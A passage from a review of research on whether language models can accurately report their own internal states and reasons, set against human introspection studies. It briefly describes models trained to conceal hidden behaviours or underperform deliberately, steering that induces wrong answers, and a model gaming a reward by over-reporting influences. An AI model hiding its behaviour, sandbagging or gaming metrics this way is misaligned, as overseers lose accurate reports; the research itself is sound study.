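Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, measured this difference using ratings of emotive states. They had Llama 3.2 3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday subjects such as meal planning, with another model playing the user. After each turn, they asked Llama to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and to output only the number. They asked each question separately, so Llama's context never included its earlier ratings.

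When the model always gave its most likely digit, the ratings barely varied. From the fourth turn on, the focus rating at each turn was the same in all 40 conversations. The entropy of the digits ranged from 0.03 to 1.10 bits, depending on the state being rated, compared with a maximum of 3.3.

Martorell and Bianchi then calculated an average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

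If the model gives 7 a probability of 90 percent and 8 a probability of 10 percent, the weighted rating is 7.1. If the split is 60 to 40, it is 7.4. The most likely digit is 7 in both cases. The entropy of the weighted ratings was 3.1 to 3.7 bits. It can exceed 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten values, because weighted ratings can take more than ten values. These figures measure how much the ratings vary, and random noise would vary too.

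To test whether the ratings tracked anything inside the model, Martorell and Bianchi also measured each state from the model's activations. Much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no", they found a direction in the activations for each state, such as one that separated prompts to be happy from prompts to be sad. They then measured how far the activations pointed in that direction during the reply before each rating question. The rank correlation between this measure and the weighted rating ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17.

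Adding one of these directions to the model's activations also moved the matching rating the expected way. The ratings for happiness, interest and focus differed by 1.5 to 3.2 points between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other way.

Martorell and Bianchi argue that this requires some privileged access, because the rating changed while the conversation stayed the same. The change does show that the internal state affects the rating, which is enough for Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight sense of introspection. But a "happy" direction might raise the number just as it makes any other text more cheerful. In ordinary conversations, the model might also infer its rating from the dialogue. Having another model rate the same conversations would show how much an outsider could infer.

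The results varied across other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations rose to 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but the correlation for impulsivity was not significant and the one for focus was negative. The correlation for happiness was 0.49 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.28 in Gemma 3 4B. Martorell and Bianchi caution that the directions may partly capture tone or persona, and that a procedure tuned for one model may measure another badly.

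### Detection that fades before the output

A model's final probabilities can also hide information present in earlier layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered a model's activations during one turn and asked about the change in the next. They used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network's 64 layers. The signal appeared at about layer 48. After an alteration, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. When the model was given no explanation of how it might detect the change, "no" remained its most likely output.

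They also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked it to reply with the number of the one they had injected. They shuffled the list between runs, so a tendency to produce words about the concept would not be enough to pick the right digit. Near the end of the network, the probabilities over digits carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine candidates down to three. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

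The 1.66-bit figure comes from the best of 24 prompts. The figure was 1.05 bits with the prompt that explained how the model could access its earlier activations, and 0.61 bits without the explanation. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such readings show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

It is unclear why the signal fades. Training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Macar and colleagues found gate features in Gemma that promote a "No" by default. Such features are a plausible mechanism, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test for them.

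Accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the question. When researchers asked whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", the model distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 68 to 84 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy was highest when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation that had helped the first model reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A single "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to report.

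### The drift towards "yes"

A rise in the probability of "yes" can be misleading too. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They measured its preference as its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", before the scores were converted into probabilities. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO".

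The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the difference by 3.19. After adjusting for the model's usual preference, Hahami and colleagues calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3 percent. They then made the same injections while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, as Lindsey had done, and the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical. The injection had made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Even with the strongest injection, the model would usually have answered "NO", because a rise of 3.19 was not enough to overcome its starting preference for that answer.

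*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same drift in small models, but this drift does not explain every positive result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers, although shifts reached 25.8 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

Hahami and colleagues also ran tests in which a general shift towards answering "yes" could not improve the model's score. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model for the number of that sentence. It was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. At the highest accuracy, each reply gave about 2.4 bits of information on the location, if the errors were spread evenly over the other nine sentences. In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different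 strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time.

The same small model whose yes-or-no answers revealed nothing could locate a disturbance, which shows that a poor choice of question can hide an ability. It succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer, and its performance fell to chance beyond about layer 10. The model may have picked the sentence that seemed strangest, as it might if someone had garbled the words, so Singh and colleagues' objection that models confuse altered activations with odd text still stands.

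### Confidence in an answer

The best-supported short self-reports are about confidence. Researchers can check them against how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence will be correct.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, is an influential early paper in this research. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, cites it as the origin of the practice of comparing the probability a model gives to a multiple-choice answer with the answer's chance of being correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites it for two other measures: P(True), the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct, and P(IK), the probability it gives to knowing the answer at all.

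When models state their confidence as a number, they use few of the available values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated confidence lies between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of responses on a scale from 0 to 100. A response can then carry at most 2.4 to 3.4 bits of information, compared with a maximum of 6.7 if all 101 values were equally common. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better, relative to the models' ability on the questions, although its maximum is lower.

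Models also judge their answers somewhat better after giving them. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after an answer was better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, with the largest improvement in mathematics. Probes trained on the models' activations did better still, so the stated number probably leaves out some information the network has.

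### Multiple choice and short answers

The format of the original question might affect how well a model can judge its answer. *I-CALM* (2026) explains that uncertainty is concentrated on one choice in a multiple-choice question but spread over a sequence of tokens in a free answer. The options might also help a model recognise an answer it could not recall unaided.

Ackerman tested whether models use their confidence to make decisions, without asking them to state it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate performed on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. If the model can judge its own knowledge, it should pass along the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's answers in an earlier test.

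In an interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. The two sets of questions differed in both subject and format, so Ackerman made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. Several models that hadn't improved their accuracy by delegating on the short-answer factual questions did so on the multiple-choice version, and far fewer models did so on the science questions when these required short answers.

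Other differences explain much of this gap, so it is only weak evidence that models need to see the options to know how confident they are. Some models delegated too often or too rarely, which can cancel out the benefit of good judgement. Models also sometimes changed their answers between the test and the game. Finally, a model guessing among four options has a 25 percent chance of being right, whereas a guess at an obscure fact without options is almost always wrong.

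Ackerman therefore also measured how closely the decision to delegate matched the model's earlier success or failure. By this measure, most models showed some ability in both formats, and the differences were less apparent. In the later paper, which tested more models and controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as question length, Ackerman found no significant difference between formats (P = 0.08). The format seems to affect how well models act on their confidence more than whether they have access to it.

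That access is limited. With the same controls, the correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was at most 0.3. For models whose probabilities were available, the correlation between uncertainty in the first test and the decision to delegate reached almost 0.5. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a factual question called for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

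### Being right and knowing why

Knowing that an answer is probably right takes much less information than knowing why the model gave it. Suppose a model gives "No" a 90 percent probability for two candidates, for one because of inexperience and for the other because of a reviewer's note. A perfect report of the model's confidence would be the same for both, and it wouldn't show that the note had raised the probability of "No" for the second candidate from 55 to 90 percent.

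Even a model that acts on its confidence may explain its actions badly. Claude Opus 4.1, which did not do especially well in the Delegate Game, often volunteered explanations of its decisions when the prompt did not limit it to a single letter. Ackerman found that these explanations often contradicted each other from one response to the next.

Confidence is also easier to check and to train than reasons. Anyone with an answer key can tell whether a model's 90 percent was justified, but checking a reason means changing the input or the activations to see what affects the answer. For the employer, even confidence is harder to check, because there is no answer key for whether a candidate deserved an interview. Rerunning the model would show how consistently it answers "No", but not whether that answer is right.

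A short format could still be useful for reporting reasons. The employer could ask which of four factors mattered most, shuffling their order each time, and the model could answer in only two bits. This would avoid the tendency to answer "yes", just as asking for the number of the altered sentence did. The model could still choose whichever factor sounds most sensible, so a researcher would need to test the model on similar files where reruns had shown that different factors decided the answer.

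## How people do when asked to explain quick judgements

If an employer asks a colleague why she turned down a candidate, her answer will probably sound reasonable, but the employer cannot see what produced her decision. An employer who asks a model has much the same problem. Psychologists have studied people's explanations of their decisions for half a century, and their disagreements are similar to those among researchers who study models.

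### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

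In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before answering some apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

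This is much like a hint test, and the results need the same caution. If 10 percent of students would have given the expected word anyway, the cue caused only about half of the answers that gave it, so "My mother uses Tide" may often have been a true reason. When asked directly, about a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably influenced them. But for some words, more students reported an influence than the cue could have affected.

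People also credit factors that made no difference, so their explanations can be unfaithful as well as incomplete. In one experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description did not change how moving readers found the passage, but 86 percent of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving.

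Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the results of thinking from the process that produces them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they remembered it. One man told them he knew exactly how he had done it, because he had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that the uncle's surname was only an intermediate result, and the man had no idea how he had remembered that. In their view, people know a lot about what they felt, intended or paid attention to, and mistake this for knowledge of how they reached a decision.

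Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their judgements using common ideas about what causes what. If so, an outsider with the same ideas should explain the judgements equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this, which the stocking study had not done. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file said how such facts would affect their own ratings.

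The table shows how closely the participants' reports matched the facts' real effects and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Quality rated | Correlation with real effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

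The participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people already know which facts should count. The observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is not evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's. Song, Lederman and colleagues apply almost the same standard to models by requiring privileged access.

The experiment is weaker evidence than these correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only five facts and group averages, so it cannot show whether any individual knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the participants had some access to their mental processes.

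Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two researchers were themselves bad at predicting which factors would have an effect. They also acknowledge that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people can never be accurate.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

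In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify false explanations in individual people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

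Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Counting swaps they reported later, they detected at most 26 percent. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to look at the faces, but even then, with faces that looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27 percent of swaps.

Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the photograph they had been handed. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that applied only to their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were handed looked solemn. Some reasons were so general that they could have applied to either face.

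Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people might invent most of their explanations even for real choices. This seems too strong, because the explanations of real choices could still be mostly true even though a listener can't distinguish them from false ones.

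The effect is not limited to faces. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped samples of jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to mention them. (Those interviews were, of course, self-reports too.)

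Choice blindness, as the researchers call it, shows that people can explain a choice without drawing on their original reasons for it, but not that they never had access to those reasons. Someone who has forgotten which face they chose will naturally describe what is attractive about the one in their hand.

### Did the experimenters ask the right question?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the choices in the stocking study. People may have examined the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. If they preferred the newer pair whenever it seemed at least as good, they would often have chosen the last one. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order in which they looked. A person who said they had judged the stockings by quality, and denied choosing by position,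 would then be right.

Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people might hold off choosing until they had seen the later items. This is a good objection, but people's explanations were still incomplete. The stockings were identical, so anyone who thought the last pair was better was mistaken, and people seem not to have known that they favoured whatever they saw last. An employer would want to know if someone reviewing job applications had the same habit.

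*Unconscious influences on decision making* examines claims of unconscious influence in several areas of decision research and argues that poor tests of awareness undermine much of the evidence. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the tests but think the review understates the evidence for unconscious influence. They also argue that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes use information they cannot report.

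*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics test whether people know the causes of a decision, when introspection is properly about the process of deciding. On this view, a person might be well aware of comparing two pairs of stockings without knowing why one seemed better. This may answer the stocking study's challenge to introspection, but it is little help to an employer who wants to know the causes of a decision.

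Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) offers a more practical way to decide which reports to trust. They hold that reports are dependable when people say what is in their working memory as they do a task. Reports are less dependable when people give them later or have to explain causes, because they then have to remember or infer the answer. By this standard, asking "Why did you choose that one?" after a quick choice is a poor way to learn the reason for it.

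Better questioning may help people explain their choices. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but guided some participants to describe carefully how they had made their choice. These participants detected about 80 percent of the swaps. The researchers conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right help. However, the questioning may also have helped participants remember the face they had chosen, which would be enough to detect a swap.

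### Choosing between homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that people can explain their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute.

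The researchers then fitted mathematical models of decision-making to each person's choices, to estimate the weights and the method the person had used. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the home studies had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average prediction was 0.44.

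Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

To find out whether an outsider could do as well, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices of one participant and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had set.

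The participants may have known things about themselves that the observers did not, such as a strong dislike of small homes, and could have inferred their weights from this knowledge without any access to how they had made these choices. Morris and colleagues do not rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

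The conditions were also favourable, because the attributes were laid out in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing (though not that they would have to report it). Real choices are rarely set out so clearly. Participants also described a pattern across 100 choices, much as the models trained by Plunkett and colleagues reported their general weights. Someone can know that size usually matters most to them without knowing why they rejected a particular home.

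These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they first appear to. People comparing homes know that they are considering size and price, but few people think of a product's position on a table, or a word they learned earlier, as a consideration. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be accurate when an influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the judgement. The remaining disagreement is about where that accuracy comes from, and the comparison with observers suggests that shared ideas about causes are not the only source.

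### Mental arithmetic

None of these tasks is much like asking a model for only a number. Mental arithmetic is closer, because it produces a short answer that people can reach in several ways. It also seems to be a favourable case for introspection, since Morris and colleagues give its steps as an example of thinking that people experience consciously and can report. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 usually knows they did so. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1, but no such step appeared in its activations.

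Simpler sums are harder to explain. An adult might remember that 6 + 9 is 15, or work it out by adding 10 and subtracting 1, and either can take about a second. In *Telling Stories* (2001), Kirk and Ashcraft found that people reported a method for simple arithmetic more often when the instructions favoured it. The instructions may have changed only the reports, or they may also have changed how people did the sums. Researchers can't tell which from the reports alone, so they need other evidence, such as how long each answer took.

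In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998), Siegler and Stern used response times to check children's reports of how they solved arithmetic problems. The problems, such as 18 + 5 − 5, can be solved without calculation because the last two numbers cancel. Many children began to answer too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said they had done the calculation. They reported using the shortcut only later.

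The children seem to have used the shortcut before they were aware of it. But they may have noticed it and been unable to describe it, or thought the teacher's method was the right thing to say. The same doubt applies to Claude's explanation of its sum. In both cases, the researchers knew the explanation was wrong only because they had independent evidence of the method used.

### How models compare

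Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with common ideas about causes. Delay alone does not affect a model's explanation, because the model can recompute its earlier activations from the same conversation. The explanation could still get worse if the developer has replaced the model with a newer one, since the new network never made the decision.

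The distinction between process and product applies quite well to models. In the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" was an intermediate product, much like the uncle's surname. Claude may be able to report such a product without being able to explain how it was computed. For many purposes, knowing the product is enough. If "inexperienced" was the intermediate product that led to a "No", the employer does not need to know how the network computed it.

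People and models also have different information to draw on when they explain themselves. A person has a partial memory of the decision, which may include thoughts they never said aloud. A model has an exact copy of its earlier activations, though it may not use them. If the model wrote a chain of thought, that text is a little like a recording of someone thinking aloud, which is the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trust most. However, the reasoning in it may not have determined the answer.

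The biggest practical difference between people and models is that experimenters can control the cause of a model's answer much more precisely. A person who has judged an application once will remember it the second time, so psychologists usually have to compare groups. Comparing groups can show that position affected people's choices on average, but not whether it affected a particular person. A researcher can run a model on the same file many times, with and without an earlier reviewer's note, and measure how much the note changes the probability of a "No". Plunkett and colleagues could even choose the weights their models would use.

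Choice blindness experiments can show that an individual's explanation is false, but they do so by changing the outcome of the choice, not its cause. Gurnee and colleagues similarly committed Claude to an option it had not preferred, and Claude usually defended it. In Lindsey's experiment, by contrast, models usually disowned a word inserted into their reply, but that word was unrelated to the conversation, so it was probably much easier to notice than a swapped photograph.

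Morris and colleagues propose an experiment on people that would be more like the best experiments on models. Researchers would use subtle visual cues to change how people make choices, in a way that common sense would not predict, then test whether people could report the change. An accurate report would be hard to explain without introspection.

### Where the comparison fails

Language models learned to explain themselves from human text, and some of the explanations in that text were probably invented. A model may therefore invent similar explanations, and leave out the same odd influences on its answers, without sharing whatever causes people to confabulate.

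Nisbett and Wilson's theory may describe models better than it describes people. They think people explain their judgements by drawing on ideas supplied by their culture, and a model's training text contains a great many of those ideas. But the ideas are about people. If a woman says that good academic results raised her opinion of an applicant's intelligence, she may be relying on common sense, but it is based on people like her. The same explanation from a model is right only to the extent that the model judges applicants as people do.

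People's advantage over observers also doesn't show that people can introspect and models cannot. Human observers have different tastes and experiences from the person they observe, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu compared their models with nearly identical ones. Nobody can test a person against such a close copy. The human studies are more like Binder and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Llama, in which each model did have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

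Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about as rarely as people noticed swapped faces, but these rates also cannot be compared directly, because one test changed the model's internal state and the other changed a photograph. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same applications, vary the same facts, and ask for reasons in the same format. They would also have to establish separately what had influenced each, because a fact that sways a person may have no effect on a model.

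## Whether training can make short self-reports reliable

Ferrara's probe could usually detect that someone had altered a model's activations, but the model could not when asked. If the model lacks only a connection between its activations and what it says about them, training might supply it. Researchers have trained models to report several kinds of internal state, often with good results. It is less clear whether training a model to report one kind improves its reports of others, such as its reasons for an answer.

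### Detecting injected concepts

Ferrara fine-tuned one model to report alterations to its activations, then tested it on alterations in directions not used in training. The model answered correctly on all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to say whether a concept had been injected and, if so, to name it. They used 500 concepts for training and tested the models on 121 others. Some training examples contained no injection, some contained a random vector for the model to ignore, and some had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept.

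Qwen 2.5 32B performed best, detecting 95.5 percent of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9 percent before training, and naming the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3 percent. In the main test, none of the seven models reported an injection on trials without one, though Gemma 2 9B did so on 4 to 6 percent of such trials in a separate test that varied the injection's position in the prompt.

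The ability was narrower than it appears from these figures. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had trained the models on concept vectors computed by only one of several methods. They tested Gemma on vectors from other methods, all scaled to the same size. In the table, a similarity of 1 means a vector points in the same direction as the training method's vector, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

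| Method of computing the vector | Similarity to the training method | Injections detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

So Gemma had learned to recognise a particular range of directions. It had not learned to notice interference in general.

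The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, although weakening the added training by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Being able to detect injections did not help models resist them. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma gave the wrong answer 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent before training. The part of the network that produced the report apparently had little control over the part that produced the answer.

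### Reporting learned behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own behaviour. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its behaviour when attached. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

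The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. That lead is modest, and the investigator could make ten guesses about each model, so it could give nine false descriptions without lowering its score.

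False alarms are the method's main weakness. With the adapter attached, models trained to hide their abilities reported hiding them in 33.0 percent of responses, but similar models that did not hide their abilities also reported it in 15.8 percent. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that on the original Llama, many of the reported behaviours come from the adapter's training examples and are not real. If an employer attached such an adapter to an ordinary model, the model might report a bias against older candidates that it does not have.

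Accurate reports can also appear without any training in self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters, each with random weights for five attributes. Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported matched its choices only weakly (0.25). With more of the same training, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

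Over the same period, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The smaller Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but its reports improved markedly when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is represented early enough for later layers to turn it into words.

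### Reading supplied activations

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and ask a second model about its reasoning. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations that a researcher gives them. The researcher records activations from one run and adds them at placeholder positions in a new prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training set had about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and exercises in predicting the words before or after those whose activations were recorded.

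The oracles could sometimes extract information that did not appear in the text. Some of the models under study had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. But Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

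A researcher could give an oracle the activations from the position where the model wrote "No" and ask what had counted against the candidate. A separate copy of the model would then be reading states that the researcher had chosen, so its answer would not be a self-report. Like a probe, the oracle might also detect information that had no effect on the decision.

### Predicting what would change an answer

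Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to asking models for their reasons. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what it would become. In a second task, the models predicted what Qwen would write after a researcher replaced some of its activations, for instance with activations from a sentence about Rome while Qwen was reading one about Paris. The table gives the share of predictions that were right in every detail.

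| Model making the predictions | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The training clearly worked, and a trained copy of Qwen predicted the original Qwen's answers much better than Llama did. The result on the second task is less impressive than it looks, because the trained copy still scored 59.9 percent when Li and colleagues left the replacement activations out of its input. It must have worked out most of its predictions from the text.

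Li and colleagues take the gap between Qwen and Llama as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues reply that a network is built to work with its own activations, so it will interpret them better than another network can, even without introspection. A third task supports this reply. When the models had to describe which kinds of text activate a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B.

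The reply is weaker for the hint task, where the models were given only text. On that task, Qwen may have simulated how it would answer without the hint, as the models in *Looking Inward* seem to have done. But Li and colleagues did not compare Qwen with a nearly identical model on this task.

### A new detector or better access

Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their experiments because fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for one task without improving introspection in general. Gemma's failure with unfamiliar vectors is consistent with this concern. Ferrara's test does not resolve it, because it used new directions but the same kind of alteration as in training.

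Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a further problem. They trained small models to report the activity of a single neuron, or unit, in their network at a chosen word. If the neuron responds to names of colours, a model could learn to report a high value whenever it reads "red", without using the neuron's value. They call this causal bypass. To detect it, they replaced the neuron's value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match.

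After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text but mostly failed this check, especially for neurons in late layers. Tang and colleagues then made the replacements part of the training, which minimised

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary predictions)

Here w sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and β keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The reports then followed the replaced values much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali.

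In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the trained reporting skill extended to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers outside the training. This might only be because a model cannot guess which neuron a label like "N10.24" refers to. But when plain-English descriptions of features replaced the labels, reports on new features were accurate only for values that occurred naturally, which suggests that the reports were again bypassing the features' internal values. The models were small, and in the neuron experiments an added output unit produced the number, so the "report" was rather like a probe's output. Even with these limitations, a trained report can be accurate almost every time without depending on the state it describes.

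There is also some evidence that training brings out an ability the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single vector added at one layer, and the model still described its behaviour 2.38 times as often as without it. One vector can hardly contain descriptions of many different behaviours, so the information was probably already in the model. The adapter method also worked weakly on behaviours that a model had before the adapter's training began. Models reported these behaviours 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with never without the adapter.

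In *Self-Interpretability*, training GPT-4o to report how much weight it gave different factors in some decisions made its reports more accurate for decisions it had no fine-tuning for, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This is the transfer result closest to explaining decisions, but the model reported general weights, not the reasons for a single decision.

### Learning to mention the hint

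Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever it says that an earlier reviewer's note influenced its decision. The easiest way to earn the reward is to say this about every note. If notes decide three in ten of the cases in which they appear, the model will get a perfect score on a test that counts only how many real influences it reports, even though its reports are false in the other seven in ten.

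Li and colleagues guarded against this by using hints that changed the model's answer on only about half of the questions. But a model could still learn which questions hints usually affect, and recite that. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) found a way to separate such recitation from knowledge of the model's current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using explanations that were correct for its behaviour before training. Training then changed some of its answers, so some of the explanations it had learned to give were no longer true.

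The result depended on whether the training also penalised changes in the model's answers. With the penalty, the answers changed less, and the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than the old behaviour they came from. On new questions about hints where the old and current behaviour differed, the model described its current behaviour 79 percent of the time. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better. Nearly identical training can therefore teach a model either to describe its current behaviour or to repeat descriptions of its old behaviour, and Guo and colleagues cannot yet fully predict which will happen.

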